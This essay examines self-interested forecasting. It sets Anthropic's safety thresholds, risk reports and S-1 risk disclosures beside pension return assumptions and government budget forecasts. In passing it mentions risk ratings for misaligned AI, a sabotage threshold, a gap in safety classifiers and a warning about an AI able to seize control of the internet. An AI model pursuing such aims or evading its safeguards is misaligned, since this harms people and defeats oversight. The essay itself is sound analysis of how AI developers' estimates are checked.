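# Biased Self-Forecasts and How to Read AI Developers' Estimates of Risk and Progress

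## What is a self-interested forecast, and what do AI developers forecast about themselves?

A self-forecast is an estimate that an organisation publishes about its own future results, progress or risk. Governments forecast their deficits, builders forecast the cost of their bridges, and banks estimate possible losses on their loans. These forecasts are worth listening to because the organisation usually knows more about the subject than outsiders do. But the organisation often also gains from a higher or lower number, which makes the forecast self-interested. AI companies now publish self-forecasts about how fast their systems are improving and how dangerous those systems might be. Few outsiders can see the evidence behind these forecasts.

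In November 2025, the staff of CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, had to recommend what yearly return the fund should expect on its investments. The more a fund expects to earn, the less it has to collect today from public employers and workers. In CalPERS's *Asset Liability Management* (2025), the staff drew on a survey of 15 financial institutions, whose assumptions implied returns from 5.0% to 8.3% for the portfolio the staff preferred, with a median of 6.9%. They recommended keeping the existing 6.8%, and the board kept it. The staff acknowledged that once a fund realises its rate is too high, lowering it is very difficult, because contributions go up immediately. When the CalPERS board cut the rate from 7.5% to 7% in December 2016, the state, local governments and school districts had to pay billions of dollars more each year, according to Center for Jobs' *CalPERS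 cuts earnings forecast; school districts to pay more for pensions*. This doesn't make 6.8% wrong, and CalPERS (2026) reported that the fund earned 6.81% a year over the 20 years to June 2026.

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, faced a comparable choice a year later. On 10 November 2026 it told prospective shareholders that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold concerns AI speeding up AI research enough to double the earlier pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had defined the threshold, gathered the data and decided that the threshold had been met.

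In both cases, informed people could defend a range of answers, and the organisation with the most at stake chose one. An unwelcome answer would hurt the organisation immediately, while a wrong one would do harm later, perhaps to someone else. Anthropic still gave the answer that brought it new obligations, so an organisation's interest in an estimate does not determine what estimate it will give.

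### Bias and the single miss

Bias is an average error in one direction across many forecasts. Suppose two pension funds each publish five forecasts of their returns. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, in percentage points, and the figures are invented.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average error | Average size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | +3 | −4 | 0 | −2 | +3 | 0 | 2.4 |
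| Fund B | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +3 | +2 | 2.0 |

After one forecast, the funds look the same. Each expected 3 points more than it earned, and even an unbiased forecaster will be too high about half the time. After five forecasts, Fund A's errors cancel out, while Fund B has been too high every time. A forecaster equally likely to err up or down would have only a 1 in 32 chance of being too high all five times (one half multiplied by itself five times).

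Fund B is more accurate than fund A if one looks only at the size of the misses. A reader can also correct for fund B's kind of error. Subtracting 2 points from each of its forecasts reduces its average miss from 2.0 to 0.8. No fixed adjustment improves fund A's record.

The one-in-32 figure assumes that the five misses are independent. If a single market crash made five of a fund's forecasts wrong, that is closer to one miss than to five. This matters a lot for AI developers, who have only a few years of checkable forecasts, many about the same few trends.

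The direction in which forecasts err on average also matters. An error is in the favourable direction if it benefits the forecaster, as when a pension fund overestimates its returns or a builder underestimates costs. For an AI developer, the favourable direction depends on the estimate and the audience. For example, a forecast of astonishing progress may please investors and alarm regulators.

### Where bias comes from

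We cannot tell from an average error of +2 why the fund's forecasts were wrong. The innocent explanation is sincere optimism, where the forecaster believes a number that is too favourable. People planning a job tend to imagine it going smoothly and fail to allow for unforeseen delays, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

Strategic misrepresentation means giving a forecast that is more favourable than what the forecaster believes, to gain something. For example, to get a tunnel approved, a promoter might tell the legislature it will cost $2 billion while expecting it to cost $3 billion.

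Selection also causes bias, because optimists are more likely to join, be funded or be heard. This can happen even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten firms estimate the cost of a road that will cost $100 million, and their estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $10 million. The government hires the lowest bidder. The lowest of ten such estimates averages about $85 million, so roads built this way will overrun their estimates by about $15 million on average.

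A similar effect may influence who makes predictions about AI. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, and even more likely to join the part of it that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In the old collection of predictions it examined, the median person working on AGI was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that area. These two groups had also made 29 of the 41 public statements in the collection since 2000. The gap is only suggestive. AI Impacts conceded that the insiders might know more and that people who stayed out of the field were probably somewhat too pessimistic, so the insiders could still be right.

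The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one source of bias does little for another. A sincere optimist may well revise her figure after seeing what forty similar tunnels cost. Such a set of comparable past cases, used as a baseline, is called a reference class. The same list will not change the forecast of a promoter who already knows the tunnel will cost $3 billion. The remedy in his case is to change the incentives, either by giving the forecast to somebody with no stake in the project or by penalizing him for publishing a number he does not believe. Neither approach does much about selection, since each of the ten road firms was honest and knew its business. The remedy for selection is to ask people who did not join or did not win, or to adjust the winning estimate upward because it won.

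Organisations mix all of these. Forecast errors alone rarely show how much each one contributed, but internal papers sometimes do. If a company's private estimate was less favourable than the one it published the same week, optimism is a poor explanation for the published estimate.

### What AI developers estimate, and where

Anthropic's main American rival is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and reviews some of the developers' claims about risk. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, largely because it has recently published so much about itself.

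Forecasts of when AI will be able to do something get the most public attention. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that an AI able to lead a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away, according to the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The forecast usefully gives a deadline, but readers might still disagree in 2027 about whether any AI had been able to do this.

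Developers also estimate how far AI speeds up their own research. The usual measure is an acceleration factor, which is the current pace of a developer's AI progress divided by its earlier pace. A factor of 2 means making two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which together multiply effective computing by 9. Because progress compounds, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81 (9 times 9), not 18. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress, so an engineer who reports getting twice as much work done has not reported an acceleration factor of 2.

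Catastrophic risk is harder to quantify, and Anthropic mostly rates it in words. Its August 2026 assessment covered four kinds of threat, including misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and rated no risk higher than "low". Such ratings are hard to check against outcomes, because a year without a catastrophe is nearly as consistent with a "moderate" risk as with a "very low" one.

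Risk is closely tied to the strength of safeguards, the measures that keep people from misusing or stealing a model. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected to keep meeting its standard for protection against known types of chemical and biological weapons, but declined to guarantee this. Five weeks later, the company disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous use. The forecast looks like sincere optimism, or at least a failure to check.

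Revenue and computing capacity are the most ordinary items on the list and the easiest to test. Amodei told Fortune (2026) in December 2025 that Anthropic passing OpenAI's revenue within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". Anthropic also projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, and its revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, according to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). That leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, so the projection was too low, though a single miss is limited evidence.

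An AI developer that signs a contract for computing capacity is staking money on a forecast that customers will want it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion in late October.

These estimates reach the public by several routes, and the amount of checking varies a lot.

- **Risk reports** are documents in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. They can be candid: Mowshowitz, who had expected little from them, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose.
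- **System cards** accompany a new model and set out its test results. Outsiders sometimes contribute. For the card on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own unpaid evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the result.
- **Share prospectuses** go to the US securities regulator, and investors can sue over misleading ones. Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, Ortutay counted, and the warnings extend to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought it played the danger down quite a lot.
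- **Interviews and speeches** need nobody's approval but the speaker's. Many of the boldest dates come from them.

### Safety thresholds and the cost of crossing one

A threshold is a level of capability, risk or deficit at which a rule or a company's policy requires action. AI developers began to adopt them in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who worked out the idea with METR that year recalls that the purpose was to give a company a strong reason to get protections ready in time, by having it declare in advance that a model with some dangerous ability is unsafe to train without them. *AI and Biological Risk* describes a scheme of the same type at OpenAI, which checks whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in dangerous fields.

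Anthropic's policy currently has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel ones. Another concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research and development, and Anthropic said in November that it had met this one. The company meets it if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Otherwise, it must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, with AI's contribution to the research a plausible and substantial cause. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest progress it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI was helping much. Both comparisons require judgement, and because the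 company need only expect the doubling, a forecast can trigger the threshold before any measurement does.

Crossing a threshold used to threaten a company's product directly. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their account of the February 2026 rewrite, that the old policy also contained a commitment to pause. Anthropic has since separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but the change also makes crossing a threshold less of a threat to the company's product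 than it was.

Reaching the automated-research threshold still brings demanding obligations. Anthropic has promised that at that point it will have ambitious security projects against the world's best-equipped attackers, central logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an internal team that finds weaknesses in its safeguards better than its outside bug hunters do. This takes staff away from building products, and the company admits that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Above the threshold, it must also submit any heavily redacted risk report to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. Below the threshold such a review is largely voluntary, so a company that judges itself to be just short of it also avoids some of the scrutiny that might prove that judgement wrong.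 And if Anthropic has a model above the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it has promised to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.

The company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A developer has legitimate reasons to revise its definitions as it learns about a new technology, but anyone comparing two of its threshold decisions first has to check that both used the same threshold.

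## Why did public pension funds assume high returns, and what exposed them?

The 6.8% return assumption that the CalPERS board kept in 2025 is both a forecast of what the fund will earn and the discount rate that converts pensions due years from now into a debt owed today. A fund that raises its forecast can therefore immediately report that it owes less.

The conversion divides each future payment by one plus the rate, once for every year until the payment is due. A payment of $100 million due in 20 years is worth about $23.5 million today at 7.5% (100 divided by 1.075 to the power of 20) and $45.6 million at 4%. If the fund has set aside $20 million for it, the fund has 85% of what it needs at 7.5% and is $3.5 million short. At 4%, it has 44% and is $25.6 million short. The lower rate nearly doubles the debt and makes the shortfall about seven times as large, though the pensioners will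 receive the same money.

US state and local pension funds have unusual freedom in setting their discount rate. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), which writes the accounting rules for states and cities, tells them to discount the pensions they owe at the return they expect on their own investments.

### Who gains from the smaller debt

When a public plan reports a shortfall, the government that sponsors it has to pay extra each year until the gap closes. A higher assumed return shrinks these payments. *Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates* (Andonov, Bauer and Cremers, 2016) reports that New York's state fund raised its assumed return from 8% to 8.75% in 1989, which cut contributions by $325 million a year and helped balance the state budget. In 2012, the CalPERS actuary recommended cutting the assumed return from 7.75% to 7.25%. The board had rejected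 a similar proposal the year before because it worried about local governments that were already short of money, and this time it cut the rate only to 7.5%.

Rauh (2011), in *Research Summary*, points out that most state and local governments face legal limits on deficits and debt, and describes an underfunded pension as a loan from public employees. Politicians have few other ways to borrow so quietly. Employees who are retired or close to retirement have little reason to object, because higher contributions fall on the employer, the law protects most of what they have earned, and good returns might bring them bigger pensions. The protection isn't complete, since Rhode Island and New Jersey both suspended cost-of-living increases after years of underfunding. But most of the cost falls on future taxpayers, who aren't represented on the pension board.

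### How much did the states owe?

In *The Liabilities and Risks of State-Sponsored Pension Plans* (2009), the finance economists Robert Novy-Marx and Joshua Rauh calculated the debt of the 50 states' 116 major pension plans at different discount rates. Most of the plans used 8%. Novy-Marx and Rauh modelled the payments each plan had promised, counting only pensions that workers had already earned, and held those payments fixed while changing the rate.

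| Discount rate | Pensions owed, end of 2008 | Shortfall after $1.94 trillion of assets |
|---|---|---|
| The states' own rates | $2.87 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
| Yields on state bonds, adjusted for tax | $3.25 trillion | $1.31 trillion |
| Yields on US Treasury bonds | $5.17 trillion | $3.23 trillion |

When pension liabilities were discounted at Treasury yields, the states' shortfall was more than three times their ordinary bond debt. Ohio would have needed almost nine years of its entire tax revenue to fill its gap.

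The last two rows are far apart, so the estimate depends heavily on how safe one thinks the pensions are. Discounting at state bond yields lowers a state's measured pension debt to reflect the chance that it will default, so a state with terrible finances would seem to owe its pensioners less. Novy-Marx and Rauh therefore preferred the Treasury figure. But they took their yields from January 2009, when frightened investors had pushed Treasury yields unusually low, which makes the $3.23 trillion figure larger than it would have been in a calmer month.

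Pension funds and many of their actuaries think this exercise misdescribes how the funds invest. The National Institute on Retirement Security (NIRS), a research group that works with public pension associations, argued in *What the Low-Default-Risk Obligation Measure (LDROM) Is… And What It Is Not* (2023) that public plans hold shares, real estate and private equity as well as bonds, set contributions by what that mix should earn, and are very unlikely to move everything into bonds. If a fund will average 7%, charging today's taxpayers as though it would earn 4% makes them pay for pensions that investment gains would have covered. The funds could also cite their record. The National Association of State Retirement Administrators (NASRA), in *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2015), reported that the median fund had beaten the average assumption of 7.68% over both the 20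 and the 25 years to the end of 2014, though not over the last ten.

Novy-Marx and Rauh reply that the size of a debt doesn't depend on how the borrower invests. A homeowner can't shrink a mortgage by moving her savings from bonds into shares, but the GASB rule lets a state shrink its reported pension debt in almost exactly that way. Unlike an 8% return, the pension payments are close to certain, because state constitutions often guarantee them, public employees are a powerful group, and the federal government might well step in if a state threatened not to pay.

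The 20-year record is also less reassuring than it sounds. When it began, a ten-year Treasury bond yielded about 7%, so a fund could meet its assumed return by beating a safe bond by less than a percentage point. By 2012 the yield was below 2%, and a fund with the same assumption had to earn nearly six points more than a safe bond by taking risks.

The economists have the better argument about what a state owes. The funds have a reasonable case for using expected returns to plan a budget, but then it matters a great deal whether they estimate those returns honestly.

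### What happened where the rules differed

Andonov and colleagues tested this with data on more than 850 pension funds in the United States, Canada and Europe between 1990 and 2012. Only the US public funds could tie their discount rate to the return they expected. American company plans had to use Treasury yields and later the yields of high-quality corporate bonds. Canadian plans, public and private, also used corporate bond yields. Dutch plans had to use a flat 4% until 2004 and market interest rates after that. If US public funds' high rates reflected the return on safe investments, they should have fallen as the other funds' rates did.

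American company plans cut their average discount rate from 8.2% in 1993 to 4.4% in 2012, closely following interest rates, while American public plans kept theirs between about 7.5% and 8% throughout. To keep such a rate plausible as bond yields fell, a fund had to hold more assets that might return 8%, and US public funds did. The five-point fall in Treasury yields over the period was associated with a rise of about 15 percentage points in the share of their money in risky assets. Funds under the other rules made no such shift.

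Differences in members' ages support the same conclusion. A fund with many pensioners needs its money soon, so it would normally take fewer risks. Outside the US public sector, a 10% increase in the share of retired members was associated with a 1.7% smaller allocation to risky assets, but in US public funds it was associated with a 5.9% larger one. US public funds with more retirees owe more per member, so a lower discount rate would hurt them most.

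The researchers also recorded who sat on the boards of 113 US public funds. A board made up entirely of state politicians would put about 10 percentage points more into risky assets than a board with none. US public funds trailed their investment benchmarks by about half a point a year, although Andonov and colleagues could not rule out lack of skill as the reason.

Even with the discount rate fixed, company managers still chose the assumed return on their pension plan's assets, which counted towards the company's reported profit. For a company with $10 billion in its pension fund, raising the assumption by 0.4 percentage points adds $40 million to reported profit. NBER's *Pension Assumptions and Earnings Manipulation* (2004) summarises a study by Daniel Bergstresser, Mihir Desai and Joshua Rauh that ranked companies by how strongly the assumption affected profits. Companies at the 90th percentile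 assumed returns about 0.4 points higher than companies at the 10th. Companies that were acquiring other firms, and so had a special reason to want a high share price, assumed about 0.3 points more. The final paper, *Earnings Manipulation, Pension Assumptions, and Managerial Investment*, adds that assumptions were higher when a company was close to an important earnings threshold and when its managers were exercising stock options.

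Sincere optimism is unlikely to explain this, since a chief executive's plan to buy a competitor does not make shares more likely to rise. Agrawal and Lim, in *Where Do Shareholder Gains in Hedge Fund Activism Come From*, found something similar at companies that activist hedge funds had targeted. These companies paid less into their pension plans and raised their assumed returns and discount rates to justify it. Still, the effects that Bergstresser, Desai and Rauh measured are a few tenths of a percentage point, much smaller than the gap of more than three points between public and company discount rates in 2012.

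### Funds that had done well expected to keep doing well

Since the 2014 fiscal year, GASB has required public plans to publish the long-term return they expect from each type of asset and how much of each they aim to hold. Before that, outsiders mostly saw one overall figure for expected return. *The Return Expectations of Public Pension Funds* (Andonov and Rauh, 2021) uses the new disclosures from 228 state and local plans for 2014 to 2017 to examine why some plans expected higher returns than others.

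In 2014, 49 of the plans disclosed the same discount rate, 7.5%, though the returns they expected from their portfolios ranged from 7.19% to 11.32%. Some plans reported a simple average of yearly returns, and others reported the compound rate, which is lower when returns vary. (A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has a simple average return of zero but ends with a quarter less money.) The plans that reported simple averages expected 8.18% on average and had earned 6.53% over the previous ten years. Those that reported compound rates expected 7.53% and had earned 6.71%.

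Differences in what the funds planned to own explained only 27% of the variation in their expectations. A fund's past returns explained a good deal more. A fund that had earned one percentage point more per year than another over the last decade expected about 0.30 points more in the future, even after Andonov and Rauh accounted for its mix of assets, the volatility of its returns and the finances of its government.

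Plans under fiscal pressure also expected higher returns. If a government's unfunded pensions were larger by one year of its revenue, its plan expected returns about 0.16 percentage points higher. These plans tended to assume higher inflation or higher returns on safe assets, which raises the whole forecast without anyone having to defend a higher forecast for shares. Plans with high past returns instead assumed a bigger reward for holding risky assets. When Andonov and Rauh added the fiscal measures to their analysis, the effect of past returns grew slightly.

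A fund with exceptional investors would be right to expect higher returns than other funds, so the researchers checked whether high returns lasted. They did for a year, mostly in property and private equity, where prices adjust slowly. Over longer periods the advantage disappeared or reversed. In listed shares, which made up nearly half of the typical portfolio, funds that did well one year did no better than others the next, yet funds still extrapolated from their past returns. Greater risk-taking did not explain the pattern either.

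The funds also acted on their forecasts. Each extra percentage point of past return went with a target for risky assets about two points higher. This is weak evidence that the funds believed their forecasts, because a fund that only wanted to justify a high discount rate would also buy more shares. Better evidence is that funds extrapolated more when their investment chief had been there for the good years, which accounted for about a third of the effect of past returns. The incentive to understate a debt doesn't explain this, because it doesn't depend on how long the chief has had the job. An earlier draft, *The Return Expectations of Institutional Investors* (2018), found that the choice of investment consultant was associated with about half of the effect, so some of the optimism may have come from outside advisers.

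Andonov and Rauh compared American public plans with each other, and all of those plans followed the same GASB rule. If the rule raised every plan's forecast by a percentage point, their comparison would not show it, because the differences between plans would stay the same. Comparing US public plans with Canadian, European and company plans is a much better way to detect a shared incentive, while comparing US plans with each other is a better way to explain why one fund's forecast is higher than another's. Together, the comparisons suggest that the accounting rule kept rates high for all US public plans, and that some funds then raised their forecasts further because they sincerely read too much into good years.

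Investment staff usually forecast returns, while the board chooses the discount rate with its actuaries. In a quarter of the cases Andonov and Rauh examined, the board's rate was higher than the expected return. In 2017, for example, Florida's pension system reported an expected return of 7.1%, but the conference that sets its funding policy chose 7.5%, so the state was budgeting on a higher return than it reported expecting. Florida published both numbers and explained that accounting rules allowed the difference, so it didn't mislead anyone who read the report.

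### How the forecasts turned out

The nonprofit Equable Institute tracks 253 large public plans. Its *Current Assumed Rate of Return for State Pensions* (2026) reports that their average assumed return fell from 8.1% when the financial crisis began to 6.88% in June 2026. In 2006, 56 plans assumed more than 8%. None now assumes 8% or more, though funds took more than a decade to make that change, and the most common assumption is 7%.

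Setting these assumptions beside what funds then earned gives a surprising result.

| Forecast from | Average assumed return | Average return over roughly the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | about 8% | about 6.6% |
| 2015 | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| June 2026 | 6.9% | not yet known |

The first forecast was well over a point too high, and the second was a point too low. The 8.7% figure comes from Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026), which partly estimates returns for the latest year, and the figure is sensitive to the dates used. NCPERS's *Public Retirement Systems Study* (2026) found average ten-year returns of 7.5% for funds whose fiscal year ended in the first half of 2025, which would make the 2015 forecast almost exactly right.

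So the outcomes alone would not show that the funds were biased. The plans hold similar assets, and the gap in yearly returns between the 25th and 75th percentile funds has halved, from 8.6 percentage points in the decade to 2016 to 4.3 since. Nearly all of them looked foolish after one crash and prudent after one long boom. The boom might not last. Equable estimates that 8% to 10% of the funds' assets are in companies tied to AI, and that the average fund has less than a 50% chance of earning 7% over the next decade.

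Even the realised returns are partly estimates. About 27% of public pension assets, up from 9% in the early 2000s, are in private equity, property and similar holdings that have no daily market price. Their reported value comes from a model or a recent deal, and private equity managers often value their own funds' holdings.

A longer period helps somewhat. CalPERS assumed a 7.75% annual return in 2006 and earned 6.81% a year over the next two decades. Compounded for 20 years, that gap of less than a percentage point meant that each dollar invested at the start grew to about 16% less than the fund had counted on.

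Shortfalls like this became debt. Equable traced the causes of $1.33 trillion of the unfunded pensions that built up between 2000 and 2024. Returns below the assumption accounted for 26%, and changes to the funds' assumptions, mostly lower expected returns, for 36%. Lowering the assumption doesn't lose any money, but it adds to the recorded debt a shortfall that the earlier optimism had left out. Another 21% was interest on debt that governments were not paying down fast enough. Employers paid 9.3% of payroll into public pensions in 2001 and now pay 31.8%, more than two-thirds of which goes towards old shortfalls. After four good years in a row, the plans are still about $1.13 trillion short.

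### What corrected them

The rule for company plans changed reported debts the most because it stopped companies from choosing their own discount rate. Since 2008, a company has had to discount its pensions at bond yields that the US tax authority publishes every month, so it can't raise the rate by predicting higher returns on shares.

GASB chose disclosure instead. The asset-by-asset figures gave researchers the evidence they needed, but it is unclear whether they made boards more careful. The average assumed return fell by about 0.06 percentage points a year between the financial crisis and 2015, and by about 0.07 points a year from then until 2026. The same GASB statement requires a plan that expects to run out of money to discount the pensions its assets won't cover at a municipal bond rate. This lowers the rate for the worst-funded plans, but only if their own projections show that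 the money will run out.

The latest correction came from the actuaries' own profession. In 2016 a task force suggested that every pension valuation done for funding purposes should include a solvency figure, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *ASOP No. 4* (2024). After years of drafts, the board adopted the requirement in December 2021, and it took effect in February 2023, according to the Conference of Consulting Actuaries' *Revised ASOP No. 4 Requirements (in Addition to LDROM)* (2023). An actuary must now calculate what the plan would owe if it held only very safe bonds, and report this figure, called the low-default-risk obligation measure, beside the usual one. In the example of the $100 million payment, readers would see both the $23.5 million and something like the $45.6 million. An AI developer could put a second estimate beside its own in much the same way.

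Actuaries must follow these standards to belong to their professional bodies (NCPERS, 2022), so the rule did not need the agreement of 50 legislatures or of the boards that preferred the old number.

Four pension organisations put together NIRS's *ASOP 4 Toolkit*, with help from more than 30 pension directors, staff, actuaries and communications experts, partly to prevent "misuse" of the new figure. NIRS stressed that the figure does not change how much a government pays in. Some actuaries were delighted with the figure, and *ASOP 4 Update* argued that it reflects economic reality better than anything plans previously had to report.

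Both may be right, because a government can publish the second figure and keep budgeting with the first. In June 2026, Alaska's pension board considered alternatives to its assumed return of 7.25% but kept it, according to the Alaska Division of Retirement and Benefits' *Actuarial Experience Study* (2026).

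## Why are government budget forecasts too optimistic, and do independent forecasters help?

A finance ministry has to plan next year's spending before it knows how much tax it will collect. It usually starts with a forecast of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Wages, profits and sales tend to rise with GDP, and the taxes on them rise too, so the ministry can turn a growth forecast into a revenue forecast. It then subtracts what the government has already promised to spend. The more growth it forecasts, the more it expects to have left for new programmes or tax cuts.

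Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and the government takes 40% of that in tax. The ministry expects growth of 3% a year and plans to spend all the revenue this would bring, but the economy grows by only 2%. Revenue is $4 billion short in the first year, $8.2 billion short in the second and $12.6 billion short in the third, because each year's growth starts from a lower base than forecast. Unless the government changes its plans, it will borrow almost $25 billion more than it planned.

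Real budgets show a similar pattern. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) compared forecasts with outcomes for 15 European countries between 1999 and 2007. For each percentage point that growth fell short of the forecast, the budget balance (revenue minus spending) was worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP.

A government that forecasts high revenue can announce a tax cut immediately, and it may be out of office by the time the revenue falls short.

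### How far off the forecasts are

Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries and found that governments overestimated both growth and their budget balances. The table shows the average overestimates from the NBER's summary of that study, *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011). It also shows figures for 17 European countries from Frankel and Schreger's *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (2013).

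| Years ahead | Growth rate, 33 countries | Budget balance, 33 countries | Budget balance, 17 European countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 points | 0.2% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP |
| Two | 1.1 points | 0.8% of GDP | 1.3% of GDP |
| Three | 1.8 points | 1.5% of GDP | 2.4% of GDP |

The one-year errors are fairly small. Forecasts three years ahead are more uncertain, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. American and British forecasters overestimated the budget balance three years ahead by around 3% of GDP, about as much as their countries' average deficits. In effect, they kept predicting that the deficit would disappear within three years.

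Forecasters made larger errors during booms. In the European countries, for each percentage point that output was above its long-run trend, forecasts of the next year's budget were too optimistic by an extra 0.6% of GDP, and three-year forecasts by an extra 1.9%. *Fiscal Pro-cyclicality and Optimistic Forecasts* (Frankel 2018) found a much smaller effect across all 33 countries, at about 0.1% and 0.3%. Pension funds that had done well expected to keep doing well, and finance ministries seem to make the same mistake. A government that expects a boom to last sees no reason to save for the next recession. Forecasters were too optimistic in slumps as well, because they expected the economy to recover sooner than it did.

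This optimism could be sincere, but that is harder to believe of Greece, which Frankel and Schreger's *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2016) calls an egregious example. In 2000 the Greek government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP in one year, below 1% in two years and a surplus in three. The deficit rose to between 4% and 5% of GDP. The government revised its forecasts instead of changing its policies, and every year for the next ten years it predicted steady progress towards a balanced budget.

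Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, after it had strengthened its budget institutions and adopted a balanced-budget target. Frankel and Schreger suggest that the government wanted to reduce the risk of missing the target. A finance minister who has promised to balance the budget benefits from an unexpected surplus, and so has a reason to make pessimistic forecasts.

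However, the ministry's caution may not explain much of Canada's record. In the 19 one-year forecasts that Frankel and Schreger compared, the Canadian government underestimated its budget balance by an average of 0.86% of GDP, and private forecasters underestimated it by 0.82%. Either the good results surprised nearly everyone, or the two groups were relying on each other's work.

### Forecasts that stopped at 3%

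Under the Stability and Growth Pact, members of the European Union (EU) have agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. A country that goes over the limit has to show how it will bring the deficit down. Only countries that use the euro can be fined, by up to 0.2% of GDP.

In Frankel and Schreger's data, euro governments forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead only once before the 2008 financial crisis. Actual deficits showed no similar drop-off above 3%. At every forecast horizon, euro governments were less likely than other European governments to predict a deficit above 3%, even though they ran one more often.

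If governments were merely optimistic, their deficit forecasts would all be somewhat too low, but some would still exceed the 3% limit, at 3.2% or 3.5%. If forecasts cluster on the permitted side of the limit and almost none fall on the other side, the forecasters probably had the limit in mind. Private forecasters, who had no rule to satisfy, predicted deficits on both sides of 3% for the same countries. A government could reply that its forecast was also a plan and that it fully intended to comply. That defence is reasonable the first time, but it weakens if the government keeps missing its forecasts. An AI developer's estimate that falls just under its own threshold deserves similar scrutiny.

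The bias was worst among euro governments already breaching the 3% deficit limit. Among governments with deficits above 3% of GDP, one-year forecasts were too optimistic by 1.7% of GDP more in the euro area than outside it, and the gap was over 2% for two-year forecasts. Euro membership made no clear difference by itself, so the extra optimism seems to have appeared when the limit began to constrain governments. The financial crisis hit some of these countries especially hard, which probably inflates the estimates, though Frankel and Schreger removed the part of the shock that all countries shared.

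The governments mostly kept their forecasts below the deficit limit by predicting rapid improvement. For each percentage point of deficit, European governments forecast that 0.47 points would disappear within a year, but only about 0.17 points did. They did not predict that surpluses would shrink in the same way.

### Can an outside body fix this?

One proposed remedy is an independent fiscal institution, a public body outside the government's control that checks budget forecasts or makes its own. Among euro governments already over the 3% deficit limit, the bias was smaller in countries where such a body published its own budget forecasts, by 2.7% of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 2.8% for two years ahead. These effects are about as large as the bias itself, which is surprising because no EU government at the time was legally obliged to use the independent forecast. Ministers may find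 it awkward to publish an optimistic forecast when a respected body has just published a worse one.

Strong national budget rules had a similar effect. Frankel and Schreger estimated that a euro country in breach could eliminate its extra bias by adopting a rule as strong as Britain's former Golden Rule, which allowed the government to borrow only for investment. The type of rule may matter too. Pina and Venes (2011), in *The Political Economy of EDP Fiscal Forecasts*, found that spending limits were associated with more prudent forecasts, while deficit and debt limits were not. This makes sense because a ministry can't meet a spending limit by predicting more tax revenue.

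But the comparison has a weakness, which Frankel and Schreger acknowledge. Countries that care about honest forecasts are more likely both to make them and to set up a body to check them, so their forecasts may already have been honest before the body existed.

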